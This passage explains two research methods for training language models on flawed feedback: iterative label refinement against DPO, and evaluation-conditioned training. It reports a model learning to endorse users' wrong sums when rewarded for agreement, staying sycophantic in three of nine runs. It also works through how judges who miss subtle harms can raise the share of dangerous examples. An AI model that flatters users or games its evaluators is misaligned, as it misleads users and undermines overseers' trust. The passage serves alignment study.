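Some flawed comparisons will remain, and a developer can change how training uses them. The example answers that models imitate before preference training contain errors too. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, use comparisons to improve the examples instead of training on the preferences directly. Each round has five steps:

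1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask a judge to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer if the new one wins, changing at most 15% of the dataset and starting with the judge's most confident choices.
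5. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the revised examples.

Ye and colleagues simulated weak supervision by having small models write the examples and judge the comparisons for larger ones. DPO brought little or no improvement over imitation alone. Because the comparisons were unreliable, DPO needed a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the model from unlearning the errors it had picked up from the examples. Label refinement did better in all four settings, which covered mathematics, database code and safe instruction-following.

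It also beat DPO when hurried people wrote 1,000 examples and supplied the comparisons. That test left out unsafe instructions, and the people seem to have judged most comparisons well, so it provides little evidence about subtle harms.

According to Ye and colleagues, the examples improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. This also depends on the new answers being good enough. If 90% of the existing answers and 50% of the new ones are right, and the judge is right 60% of the time, accepting every winning answer lowers accuracy to 75%. In their experiments, the trained models usually outperformed their examples, which makes this less of a concern.

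The condition also has to hold for each kind of content. Suppose that half of the examples are dangerous at the start, that new answers are dangerous as often as the examples behind them, and that there is no limit on replacements. If d is the dangerous share and f the judge's flip rate when a safe answer meets a dangerous one, the share after one round is d² + 2d(1 − d)f. With the flip rates from case two, this gives:

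| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous examples, plain harms | 50% | 27% | 9% |
| Dangerous examples, subtle harms | 50% | 55% | 60% |

The 15% limit would slow both changes but wouldn't reverse the second. Starting with the most confident choices could make that change worse if persuasive answers also make judges more confident.

### Telling the model who is judging

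Evaluation-conditioned training leaves the flawed feedback unchanged and describes the evaluator in each training prompt. When the model is later used, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any described in training. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) hope that the model will learn how its answers should change with the evaluator and extend that pattern to an ideal evaluator.

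In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political answers written from four slants, two progressive and two conservative. Each training prompt described the slant of its answer, and the test prompts asked for an unbiased answer. An AI grader rated 64.8% of the model's answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without descriptions and 49.4% after training with descriptions that didn't match the answers. The original model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the method avoided only about half of the drop caused by the slanted data.

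The other experiment used simple sums. A user proposed an answer, and the model said whether it was right. If the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of *s* for agreeing, with *s* between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. When the prompt then described a strict evaluator, the model endorsed wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These figures are averages over nine training runs. The model learned to use the description in six of them and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

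Both experiments gave the model a helpful pattern to extend. In one, the evaluator already rewarded honesty more than agreement whenever *s* was below 1, and in the other, the four political slants fell on both sides of a balanced answer. Non-expert judges who overlook a dangerous dose, however, mostly err in the same direction. A developer would probably also need some comparisons from pharmacists, with accurate descriptions of who judged each pair, and the model would need enough medical knowledge to infer why the two groups differ. Harris and colleagues haven't tested the method on human preference labels.
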